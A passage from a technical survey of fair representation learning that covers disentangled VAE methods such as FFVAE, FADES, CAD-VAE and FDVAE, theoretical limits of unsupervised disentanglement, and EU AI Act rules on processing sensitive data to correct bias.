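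Neither distribution has a convenient formula, so Creager and colleagues estimate TC with a second network, called a discriminator:

1. Encode a batch of people to get real codes.
2. Make fake codes by shuffling each part separately across the batch, so that one person's Z_X sits next to another person's b₁.
3. Train the discriminator to tell real codes from fake ones.
4. Average the logarithm of the discriminator's odds over the real codes. This average estimates TC, and the encoder's next update lowers it.

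Suppose that the two groups of applicants are the same size, that Z_X holds only the birth region and that Z_A holds the group. The region appears with its more common group in 80% of the real codes and 50% of the shuffled codes. A perfect discriminator gives log-odds of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for codes with this pairing and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the others, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats. Penalizing total correlation therefore pushes the region out of Z_X even though A does not cause it, just as the penalties on a single code do. A discriminator that has learned nothing would give even odds, and the estimate would be zero.

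To make a decision without using A_j, the user drops b_j or replaces it with noise. Dropping the coordinates for both sex and age protects subgroups such as older women. The encoder takes only X, so the user does not need to know a new person's sensitive attributes.

If TC is zero, the remaining code is independent of b_j. But it is guaranteed to be independent of A_j only if b_j contains everything that the code reveals about A_j. If b_j encodes some people's sex incorrectly, the rest of the code can be independent of b_j and still help identify their sex. This may explain why, in FFVAE's tests on synthetic images, increasing α made A easier to predict from its own coordinate and harder to predict from the rest of the code.

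Those images show white shapes on a black background. Creager and colleagues sampled them so that shape and horizontal position were correlated. With position as the label and shape as the sensitive attribute, FFVAE removed almost all of the demographic-parity gap and lost very little accuracy. VAEs trained without sensitive labels could reduce the gap by at most about 0.05.

FFVAE did less well on real data. On statistics from 1,994 neighbourhoods, where the three sensitive attributes were correlated with each other, it was usually more accurate than its competitors at the same gap, though not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, the task was to predict heavy makeup while protecting sex, glasses and chubbiness. FFVAE found no solution with a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. The discriminator also failed to scale to these images, so Creager and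 colleagues used a different, biased estimator of TC.

Predictors trained on the mean of each person's code, instead of a random draw from it, were more accurate but much less fair. Some of the fairness therefore came from the noise the encoder adds. A recipient who obtained several draws for the same person could average out much of that noise.

### Orthogonal codes and contrasting pairs

Sarhan and colleagues replace total correlation with fixed priors. They pull the label part Z_Y and the sensitive part Z_A towards Gaussian distributions whose means are perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Perpendicular codes can still be completely dependent. For example, Z_Y = (A, 0) and Z_A = (0, A) are perpendicular, but A can be read from either one.

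Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality does not enforce independence, so they add an entropy term. They also apply to Z_Y the classifier that predicts A from Z_A, and train the encoder to make its predictions there as uncertain as possible. On four of the five datasets, neither the orthogonality term nor the entropy term helped noticeably alone, but the two together did. The entropy term may miss information about A that Z_Y stores in another form, because the classifier learns to recognise A in Z_A. On the Adult income data, a fresh classifier trained on Z_Y predicted sex with 68.3% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the larger group. The method has no decoder, so it needs labels for training, and nobody can swap parts of the code and inspect the result.

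FarconVAE, which Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*, introduced, avoids adversaries by training on pairs. The two members of a pair have the same label and different values of A. The second can be a similar person from the data or an altered copy of the first. For text, Oh and colleagues replace words such as "he" with their opposites. Writing a tilde for the second member, the contrastive loss is

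D(Z_Y, Z̃_Y) + s(Z_A, Z̃_A) + s(Z_Y, Z_A) + s(Z̃_Y, Z̃_A).

D is the KL divergence between two code distributions, averaged over both directions, and s is a similarity that falls as D grows, either exp(−D) or 1/(1 + D). The loss pulls the label parts of the pair together and pushes their sensitive parts apart. It also pushes each person's label part away from their sensitive part, although neither distance nor orthogonality guarantees that the two parts are independent.

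A second loss swaps the label parts within the pair and requires the decoder to rebuild both original inputs. This is possible only if everything that differs between the two people is in their sensitive parts. For example, a pair might be two students who both passed the first year, one from group 0 with an ability of 70 from region 1, and the other from group 1 with an ability of 80 from region 0. The decoder can rebuild the first student from the second student's Z_Y only if the first student's Z_A contains his ability and region. With pairs like these, the label part keeps little beyond the label, and what counts as sensitive depends on how the pairs are chosen.

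On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, a classifier using FarconVAE's label part identified the person 91% of the time. A linear classifier using the same part identified the direction of the light 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, but with a standard deviation of 13 points across runs. A nonlinear classifier may recover much more than a linear one, as the results for LEACE showed.

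The loss of accuracy was clearer when FarconVAE reduced bias in the sentence codes of BERT, a language model from 2018. After BERT was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, FarconVAE cut a standard measure of gender bias from 0.291 to 0.103, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5%.

FarconVAE's encoder takes Y as an input along with X and A. Y is unknown for a new applicant, so Oh and colleagues use an ordinary classifier's prediction instead. Any unfairness in that prediction can then enter the code, which is meant to exclude it.

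### Why two parts are not enough

Jang and Wang (2024), in *FADES*, argue that a two-part code is trying to do two incompatible things. It should be complete, meaning that Z_Y determines the label and Z_A determines the sensitive attribute, and the parts should also be independent. But if the code is complete, then

I(Z_Y; Z_A) ≥ I(Y; A),

because the parts must share at least the information that Y and A share. Among the students, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass, which makes I(Y; A) about 0.02 nats for groups of equal size. This is small, but a designer who forces the two parts to be independent has to give up perfect prediction of the label or the group.

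The label and the sensitive attribute can be associated because they share a common cause or because one feature is informative about both, as baldness is about hair colour and sex in Jang and Wang's example. If the encoder stores that feature in only one part of the code, the other part loses it, and storing it in both makes the two parts dependent.

A third part can hold what Y and A have in common. *README* (2020) had already divided the code into target, protected and mutual parts, and reported equalized-odds scores on CelebA that were 6.3% to 12.6% better than FFVAE's at similar accuracy. FADES calls its shared part the sensitive relevant code, Z_R. The label predictor uses Z_Y and Z_R, and the predictor of A uses Z_A and Z_R. FADES is trained to make the two predictions, Ŷ and Â, independent among people with the same Z_R.

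The admissions example has an exact solution of this kind. Z_Y is ability, Z_R is the birth region, and Z_A is a single bit that records whether the applicant comes from the region where her group is rare. Ability and region together determine who passes, and region and the bit together determine the group. If the groups are equal in size, all three parts are independent, so the code is complete without conflict.

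FADES penalises the information that A adds about the predicted label once Z_R is known:

I(Ŷ; A | Z_R) = H(Ŷ | Z_R) − H(Ŷ | A, Z_R),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. To estimate it, training takes one person's Z_R, combines it with the Z_Y of everyone in the batch and averages the predicted labels. It then repeats this using only the Z_Y of people with the same value of A. If the averages differ, A carries extra information. A matching term covers Â and Y.

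The encoder could satisfy this penalty by putting everything into Z_R, so Jang and Wang add a term that encourages predictions made from Z_R alone to be uncertain. In their test on UTKFace face photographs, a weight of about 0.5 worked best. Larger weights increased unfairness again, perhaps because they pushed shared information back into Z_Y and Z_A.

Jang and Wang also tested whether the divided code was complete. They trained FADES and FFVAE on coloured digits, where 70% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour, and then used the models to rebuild test images with random colours. A separate classifier recognised the correct digit in 93% of FADES's rebuilt images and the correct colour in 95%, compared with 77% and 91% for FFVAE.

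### CAD-VAE's four codes

The correlation-aware disentangled VAE in *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division with different losses. Z_Y, Z_A and Z_R have 32 coordinates each, and the remaining 416 coordinates form Z_X, which holds background and other detail irrelevant to Y and A. Training requires both Y and A for every example, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation.

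Two main classifiers predict Y from (Z_Y, Z_R) and A from (Z_A, Z_R). Two opponents look for misplaced information by predicting Y from Z_A and A from Z_Y. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and train the opponents to predict as well as they can.
2. Freeze the opponents and update the encoder, the decoder and the main classifiers. The objective adds up the VAE loss, the main classifiers' errors, the total correlation of Z_Y, Z_A and Z_R, a conditional mutual information loss and a relevance loss.

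The conditional mutual information loss is meant to reduce I(Ŷ; Â | Z_R), the information that the two predictions share among people with the same Z_R. Ma and colleagues start from

I(Ŷ; Â | Z_R) = H(Ŷ | Z_R) − H(Ŷ | Â, Z_R)

and simplify it in three moves. They replace Â with Z_A, treat H(Ŷ | Z_R) as a constant, and then drop Z_R from the remaining term, leaving −H(Ŷ | Z_A). The same moves with the roles of Y and A reversed give −H(Â | Z_Y). The final loss is

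−(H(Ŷ | Z_A) + H(Â | Z_Y)),

and the opponents' predicted probabilities supply both entropies. In practice, the encoder learns to make the opponents uncertain. This resembles the entropy term of Sarhan and colleagues, except that it works in both directions and each opponent trains on the part that it later checks.

The relevance loss is meant to control what goes into Z_R. It rewards a large value of

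I(Ŷ; Y | Z_R) = H(Ŷ | Z_R) − H(Ŷ | Y, Z_R),

plus the same expression for A. The first entropy is large when Z_R alone leaves the label open. The second is small when Z_R settles the prediction once one combines it with the Z_Y of people who share a label. Together they stop Z_R from taking over the whole task.

However, the expression can reach its maximum even when Z_R is empty, provided the label is balanced and Z_Y determines Y. The pressure to use Z_R comes from the other losses, which require that Z_Y not reveal A, that Z_A not reveal Y, and that the main classifiers still predict both Y and A.

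### What the conditional mutual information loss controls

The first simplification is harmless, even though Ma and colleagues treat it as an equality. Given Z_R, the code Z_A contains all the information in the prediction Â, so replacing Â with Z_A gives an upper bound. The second simplification is doubtful because the encoder also produces Z_R, so H(Ŷ | Z_R) changes during training, and the relevance loss is designed to raise it.

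The third simplification goes in the wrong direction. Knowing less can only increase uncertainty, so

−H(Ŷ | Z_A) ≤ −H(Ŷ | Z_A, Z_R).

Ma and colleagues state this inequality and minimise its left side. The left side is a lower bound on the quantity they want to reduce, so that quantity can stay large even when the left side is small.

The earlier two-coin example shows how large the gap can be. Let Z_Y = Y and Z_A = A, and let Z_R record whether the coins differ. Neither opponent predicts better than chance, so the loss is at its minimum, but the conditional mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two binary predictions.

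The total correlation penalty detects this case, since total correlation also equals one bit here. If total correlation is zero, Z_Y and Z_A are independent given Z_R, and so are the predictions computed from them. In CAD-VAE, the total correlation penalty therefore controls the conditional mutual information, to the extent that its discriminator is accurate. The loss named after conditional mutual information instead hides A from Z_Y, which is also useful.

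An ablation suggests that both new losses matter in practice. Ma and colleagues attached CAD-VAE to the CLIP encoder and measured accuracy on FACET, a collection of photographs for testing fairness. Accuracy for the worst-off group was 70.0% with all the losses, 20.4% without the conditional mutual information loss and 24.0% without the relevance loss.

### Results on CelebA

In their main comparison, Ma and colleagues predicted whether the person in a CelebA photograph is smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute A. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the difference between the sexes in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. The published conference version, *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), changed the results for CAD-VAE but not those for its competitors.

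| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE, 2025 preprint | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| CAD-VAE, 2026 conference version | 0.939 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| FADES | 0.918 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| Orthogonal codes | 0.886 | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| FFVAE | 0.892 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

In the preprint, CAD-VAE is more accurate than FFVAE and its equalized-odds gap is less than a third as large, but its demographic-parity gap is larger. In the conference version, CAD-VAE beats FFVAE on all three measures. Its advantage on equalized odds is the safer conclusion because it is the same in both versions. However, the comparison favors CAD-VAE, because Ma and colleagues tuned every method for equalized odds, including FFVAE, which Creager and colleagues designed for demographic parity.

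Smiling is also one of the easier labels. In the preprint, with "attractive" as the label, CAD-VAE had an equalized-odds gap of 0.268 and a parity gap of 0.290. FFVAE did worse, with gaps of 0.359 and 0.310. Neither result is close to fair. The strength of the association matters on coloured digits too. In the conference version, CAD-VAE had an accuracy of 0.984 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.076 on the standard data. When 95% of the digits had their own colour, accuracy fell to 0.867 and the gap rose to 0.141.

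### What the label predictor reads

CAD-VAE trains a label predictor on both Z_Y and Z_R, but the scores in the table come from a different predictor, which Ma and colleagues trained afterwards on Z_Y alone. The reported gaps therefore may not hold for the original predictor.

The choice between the two predictors has large effects even when the split is perfect, as it is in the admissions example with ability in Z_Y and region in Z_R:

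| Parts used to predict who passes | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only, admitting 70 and above | 83% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Ability and region | 100% | 0 | 0.20 |

Both rules are counterfactually fair, but the second would not be if the shared part contained something that A causes.

Images made by swapping parts of the code suggest that CAD-VAE's shared part holds information related to both the label and the sensitive attribute. Ma and colleagues encoded CelebA photographs, swapped in parts from a reference photograph of another person, and decoded the result. When they replaced both the sensitive part, Z_A, and the shared part, Z_R, the decoder added makeup to faces that became female and moustaches to faces that became male, more so than when they replaced Z_A alone. As they moved Z_R towards the reference, the makeup or moustache gradually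 appeared. Jang and Wang obtained similar images with FADES, and found that changing FFVAE's sensitive part could produce a woman with a moustache.

The edited images look realistic. Ma and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far the edited photographs as a set differed from the originals, and obtained 1.07 for CAD-VAE, 1.17 for FADES and 1.41 for FFVAE. This score does not measure whether an edited image shows how that particular person would have looked.

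The images show that the shared part, Z_R, contains makeup and moustaches, which Jang and Wang themselves give as examples of descendants of sex. This is a problem when Z_R is used to make decisions, because a predictor of attractiveness that uses it can rate a woman by her makeup. The conditional independence requirement does not prevent this, because it applies only to comparisons between people with the same Z_R.

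The problem is worst when the label is biased. If Y comes from the later examination with the same ten-point fault, the shared part could be the group itself. Â would then be constant given Z_R, so the conditional mutual information would be zero, but a predictor that uses ability and Z_R would reproduce the ten-point penalty exactly. The relevance loss discourages a shared part that determines A, but it cannot distinguish the penalty from a harmless correlate such as the region.

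Z_R thus contains whatever Y and A have in common, whether or not A caused it. Dropping Z_R removes both the birth region and the makeup, while keeping it lets both affect the decision. To keep only one, a designer has to specify which features A causes, as methods based on a causal graph require.

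## Separating factors when the sensitive attribute has few or no labels

FFVAE, FADES and CAD-VAE use training examples labelled with A to learn which part of the code is sensitive. Many organisations have few such labels, because they never asked for people's race or because people declined to give it. One alternative is to train a VAE on X alone, with a penalty that makes the coordinates of the code independent, and hope that A ends up in a coordinate of its own. A user could later find that coordinate and drop it.

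### Why independence does not determine the code

Suppose an applicant's data X come from two independent factors, ability U and age A, both rescaled to standard Gaussians. An ideal code stores U in one coordinate and A in the other. A second code rotates the ideal one by 45 degrees:

Z₁ = (U + A)/√2 and Z₂ = (U − A)/√2.

These coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder can recover U = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and A = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2, so it rebuilds X equally well from either code. Total correlation, the measure of dependence between parts that FFVAE penalises, is zero for both codes. But in the rotated code, each coordinate's correlation with age has a magnitude of 0.71. If the user drops one coordinate, the other still accounts for half of the variance in age.

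Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Let z be a vector of two or more independent factors that has a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and

∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

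The condition on the derivatives means that changing any single factor in z changes every coordinate of f(z), so the two sets of factors are completely entangled. Every model that generates X from z therefore has a counterpart that generates the same distribution of X from f(z). A method that uses only X can't distinguish the two models, and a code that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many examples.

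The same ambiguity affects any independent factors with a density, Gaussian or not, because one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate them, and convert them back. A binary attribute has no density, so the theorem does not cover it, but the ambiguity can still arise. In the earlier example with two coin flips, Y and A, a code can store A and a bit that records whether the coins differ. These two bits are also independent, but if a user drops A, the remaining bit carries no information about Y.

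The theorem rules out a method that works on every dataset. Real images may have structure that favours the right factors, and a method can find them if its built-in assumptions (inductive biases) match that structure. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. Seed and penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

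The penalties made the coordinates less dependent, but mostly in codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution. Users normally take the mean of that distribution, and the coordinates of the mean generally became more dependent as the penalty grew. This may partly explain why predictors trained on FFVAE's mean codes were less fair than those trained on random draws.

### Unfair predictions when label and attribute are unrelated

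Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, used the same 12,600 models to study fairness when nobody records A. They assumed that A is independent of the label Y, so a predictor that always predicted Y correctly would satisfy demographic parity. They proved that a predictor based on the exact probability of Y given X can still violate it.

For example, let the label Y and the sensitive attribute A be independent fair coin flips, and let the encoder receive only their sum, X = Y + A. The label must be 0 when X is 0 and 1 when X is 2, and both labels are equally likely when X is 1. A predictor that follows these probabilities gives a positive prediction to 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, although half of each group has a positive label. Any predictor with equal rates must treat X = 0 and X = 2 alike, so it is right only half of the time,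 even if it uses a code computed from X instead of X itself. Disentanglement can help only when X contains enough information to separate the two factors.

Images usually do contain enough, but a classifier trained on a tangled code may still fail to separate them. To measure how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues took each code and let every pair of factors, such as the shape and size of an object, serve as the label and the sensitive attribute. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the label, which gave more than 90,000 predictors in total. Their unfairness score is the average over the values a of

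TV(P(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | A = a)).

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. With a yes-or-no prediction and two groups of equal size, it is half the demographic-parity gap. A code's score is the average over all its prediction tasks. On five of the seven datasets, the least fair codes scored 15% to 25%, which would be a gap of 30 to 50 percentage points with two equal groups.

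Codes that were more disentangled tended to be fairer. Locatello and colleagues computed six disentanglement scores, and all except Modularity were consistently associated with lower unfairness. The association was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate of the code is useful for predicting only one factor.

Differences in accuracy could explain the correlation between disentanglement and fairness. More disentangled codes also gave more accurate predictions, and greater accuracy alone could make predictions fairer when Y and A are independent. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each code with the five codes closest to it in accuracy. Disentanglement was still correlated with fairness on most datasets, but more weakly, and for several scores the correlation disappeared on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. Codes of equal accuracy can still differ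 in other ways, so the study does not establish that making a given code more disentangled would make it fairer. Locatello and colleagues also warn that the correlation depends on which models they included.

Computing these scores requires the true factors, so a designer without labels for A could not use them to choose a model. Locatello and colleagues tested accuracy on Y as a substitute, since it requires only labels for Y. The most accurate predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. Choosing by accuracy relies on Y and A being independent. If they are associated, a predictor can become more accurate by using A, so choosing the most accurate one may favor unfair predictors.

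### Correlated factors favour an entangled code

Labels and sensitive attributes are usually associated in real data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height and foot length. People can imagine one changing without the other, but a model trained on measurements of real people may store both in a single "size" coordinate.

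They prove that a standard VAE has a reason to do this. Write c for the true factors, p*(c) for their real distribution, and p_θ(c) for the distribution of factors that the trained model implies. The model's average log-probability for the data falls short of the best possible value by

KL(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)).

The prior of a standard VAE makes the coordinates of the code independent. If each coordinate stores one factor, the model treats the factors as independent too. It then cannot perfectly fit data in which factors are correlated, such as height and foot size, because it generates short people with large feet far too often. An entangled code can fit such data perfectly, so under these assumptions any model that does so must be entangled.

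Suppose height and foot length are standardised Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. The best disentangled model loses −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats of log-likelihood per person. A code that stores their sum and difference, each rescaled to variance 1, loses nothing, because these are independent. Training therefore pushes the model away from the disentangled code when the factors are correlated. If they were independent, both codes would fit equally well, and we couldn't use the data to choose between them.

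Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models to see how strong this effect is in practice. For 2,880 of them, they used the six unsupervised methods from the earlier study and introduced a correlation between one pair of factors in each dataset. To measure how strongly two factors are entangled through shared coordinates, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how much each tree relied on each coordinate. They then connected factors to coordinates, starting with the heaviest reliance, and scored each pair by the level of reliance at which its two factors first became joined. A higher score means the pair is harder to separate.

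| Dataset and correlated pair | Strongest correlation | No correlation | Typical other pair, strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room, and small on the other two datasets. When the correlation on Shapes3D was weak, the score of the correlated pair fell to 0.13, so the methods could still mostly separate the factors. Predictions of one factor were also less fair with respect to the other when the correlation was stronger. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem, because the other pairs remained well separated.

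In the models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one coordinate typically followed the main line of the correlation, along which object size and angle increase together, and another followed the perpendicular direction. These directions correspond to the sum and the difference in the height example. Träuble and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rolínek and colleagues, which similarly found that the coordinates of VAEs generally tend to line up with the main directions of variation in the data, whether or not those directions correspond to single factors.

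### Repairing the code with a few labels or with pairs

An entangled code may still contain the information needed to separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues tested one of their Shapes3D models on combinations of size and angle absent from training. The model reconstructed these images correctly, and the codes for these images extended the pattern of the training codes. The two coordinates therefore encoded both factors, but along the wrong axes.

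This suggests a cheap repair that works on a finished model:

1. Label a small number of examples with both correlated factors.
2. Use decision trees to find the two coordinates that matter most for predicting these factors.
3. Fit a linear regression from those two coordinates to the two factors.
4. Replace the coordinates with the regression's predictions.

On Shapes3D, 100 labelled examples reduced the entanglement score of the correlated pair of factors from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 examples the score fell to 0.15, and 10,000 brought no further improvement. Under a weaker correlation, 100 examples reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the scores of other pairs.

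The linear repair fails when the correlated factors are spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor has no natural order. Colour caused this problem in the experiments, and race would too. A small neural network can help in these cases. The images were much simpler than photographs of people or medical records, so 100 labels may be far too few for real applications.

The code still depends on A after a successful repair. If ability and age have a correlation of 0.8 among applicants, a coordinate that stores ability exactly has the same correlation with age. Dropping the age coordinate prevents a predictor from using age directly, but predictions based on ability still differ between age groups.

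Träuble and colleagues also tried a form of supervision that needs no labels. They trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, without indicating which one. The encoder processes both images, and the training procedure compares their codes coordinate by coordinate. Where the two values are similar, it replaces both with their average. The decoder must then rebuild both images, so the model has to encode whatever differs between them in the coordinates that were not averaged.

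Models trained on such pairs were much better disentangled, often perfectly, however strong the correlation was. Their predictions were also fairer. This worked even though the pairs followed the correlation in the data. When one of the two correlated factors changed, its new value came from the range that was typical given the other factor's value. The change was therefore often small, but it provided enough evidence during training that the two factors can vary separately.

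For fairness, the useful pairs would show the same person with a different sex or race, and with everything that A does not affect left unchanged. Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to intervene on such attributes, so fairness applications lack the supervision that worked best in their study.

### Withheld attributes in unsupervised codes

In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) trained unsupervised codes on survey answers and census records, then checked whether they could recover the withheld attributes from the codes. Their method, SOMtime, uses a self-organising map, a grid of prototypes. Each training step takes one person, finds the most similar prototype, and moves that prototype and its grid neighbours closer to that person's data. Each person's final code has three numbers: the nearest prototype's two grid coordinates and the distance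 to that prototype.

In one test, the inputs were 22 questions about ethics from the World Values Survey, and the withheld attribute was age. Among Canadians, no single answer had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35, but the third coordinate of SOMtime had a rank correlation of 0.85. The results for the other four countries were between 0.52 and 0.73. Bingham and colleagues also computed codes with principal component analysis, autoencoders and three other common methods, and the best linear combination of all the coordinates in those codes reached at most 0.44.

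In the census data, Bingham and colleagues first deleted every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3. The strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27, but SOMtime still reached 0.83. Many weak proxies combined into a strong one, as they do when browsing history reveals gender.

The size of the effect needs confirmation. For the 4,018 Canadians, the paper's formula gives a grid of about 440 by 440, or nearly 50 prototypes per person. With so many, the distance coordinate may partly reflect how training happened to fit each individual, so the result would be more convincing if it also held for people the map was not trained on. Bingham and colleagues also studied only attributes with a natural order, such as age and income, not sex or race.

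### Inferring the missing labels

If other features reveal A, a designer can also use them to fill in missing labels. *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for datasets where only some people have disclosed their group. Its method, FDVAE, trains a VAE with a two-part code. One part, Z_A, holds information related to A and predicts the missing labels, and the other holds the rest. To keep the parts independent, FDVAE uses two adversarial networks to estimate the largest correlation between any function of one part and any function of the other, and penalises that correlation.

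FDVAE then estimates the demographic-parity gap without assigning anyone to a definite group. If p_i is the inferred probability that person i belongs to group 1 and ŷ_i is the predicted probability of a positive label, the estimate is

Σ p_i ŷ_i / Σ p_i − Σ (1 − p_i) ŷ_i / Σ (1 − p_i).

A model trained to reduce this quantity can bring the estimated gap to zero by setting every p_i to 0.5, which makes both averages the same however unfair the predictions are. Wang and colleagues prevent this by treating the inferred probabilities as constants when they compute the gradient of the fairness loss, so the loss cannot change the inferred group memberships.

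Wang and colleagues tested FDVAE on Adult, CelebA and COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending. To simulate missing data, they hid the sensitive attribute for 20% or 40% of the favoured group and for half that share of the other group. FDVAE had the smallest demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps on all three datasets, with accuracy close to the best. On Adult, its parity gap was 0.068, compared with 0.084 for the next best method. But the six competing methods were designed to work without sensitive-attribute labels, whereas FDVAE had labels for 60% to 90% of each group. Wang and colleagues did not include a standard fairness method trained only on the people whose group was known, which would show whether inferring the missing labels is worthwhile.

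The inferred labels were often wrong. FDVAE recovered between 62% and 70% of the hidden labels, depending on the dataset and the amount of missing data. Without the penalty that separates the two parts of the code, accuracy was about four to seven percentage points lower. On Adult, with sex as A, FDVAE recovered 67.5% of the hidden labels at the lower level of missing data. Men make up about two-thirds of that dataset. If they are the favoured group, as seems likely, they make up about 80% of the people whose sex was hidden, and guessing "man" every time would have been more accurate than FDVAE.

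Errors of this size can hide most of a real gap. Suppose the groups are equally large, a share e of each group gets the wrong label, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions within each group. Then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

With 67.5% of labels correct, e is 0.325, and a true gap of 20 percentage points would look like a gap of 7 points. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the model uses high income to predict that someone is a man, it will label many high-earning women as men, and predicted incomes will differ more between the two inferred groups than between actual men and women.

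Giving uncertain labels less influence can limit the damage. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang et al., 2025) does this for networks of people, weighting each person in training according to the model's confidence in its prediction. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A sample of people with correct labels is still needed to check that, and whether the errors are related to the predictions.

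### What EU law permits

Data-protection law is one reason organisations lack labels for A. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so organisations can process them under the ordinary rules for personal data.

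The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, extended this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the original Act's stricter test.

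Under the new *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. The organisation must also:

- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- restrict and document access, and keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
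- record why it needed the data.

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The extension permits but does not require them to look for bias.

These conditions suit some methods better than others. A hospital could use patients' race to train an encoder, delete those labels and share only the codes. But an encoder that takes race as an input would need it for every new patient, which is hard to reconcile with an exceptional permission that ends once the bias is corrected.

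## Removing what the sensitive attribute causes

Even with complete labels for A, a designer still has to decide what to do with the features that A caused. Each of these features mixes the effect of A with information about the person. The faulty admissions test gives a score of U − 10A, where U is the applicant's ability and the ten-point penalty comes from her group. If the university discards the score, it removes the penalty but also loses the information about her ability.

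Discarding A's descendants can leave little that is useful for prediction. In the Adult income data, with sex as A, Kim and colleagues treat only race, age and native country as features that sex does not cause. The descendants include education, occupation, marital status and working hours, which are the most useful features for predicting income. Several methods therefore try to separate A's contribution to each descendant from the person's own. They infer the background variables with a variational autoencoder, then use its decoder to estimate what the features would have been if A had been different.

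### CEVAE's single latent variable

The first of these models came from medicine. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) estimates how a treatment changes a patient's outcome when a hidden factor, such as socio-economic status, affects both the treatment and the outcome. This factor is not recorded, but income and place of residence are noisy proxies for it. The paper's causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) represents the factor with one latent code Z that causes the features, the treatment and the outcome, while the treatment affects only the outcome.

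To use CEVAE for fairness, one puts A in the place of the treatment. Training then maximises

E(log p(X | Z) + log p(A | Z) + log p(Y | A, Z)) − KL(q(Z | X, A, Y) ‖ p(Z)).

Two further terms train networks to predict A from X, and Y from X and A, because the encoder needs both values and neither is yet known for a new patient.

This graph has no arrow from A to X, which is reasonable for an income recorded before a treatment began but wrong for the test score. CEVAE therefore stores both the ability of the applicant who scored 60 and her ten-point penalty in Z, as a plain VAE does. The term log p(A | Z) also trains the model to encode her group in Z. Changing A from 1 to 0 then leaves her score at 60, because nothing in the decoder connects the score to A.

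CEVAE also predicts Y with a separate network for each value of A. Kim and colleagues point out that the network for group 0 trains only on codes from group 0. To generate a counterfactual label for someone in group 1, the model has to feed that network the person's code, which may be unlike any in its training data.

### Making the latent independent of the attribute

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, changed the graph so that Z and A together cause both X and Y. Their training loss is

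−E(λ₁ log p(X | Z, A) + λ₂ log p(Y | Z, A)) + λ₃ MMD(q(Z), p(Z)) + λ₄ Σ_a MMD(q(Z | A = a), p(Z)).

The last term uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to pull the distribution of each group's codes towards the same prior, which makes Z independent of A. Because the decoder receives A separately, it can learn to subtract the ten points. Z can then represent the ability of 70, and the counterfactual score becomes 70.

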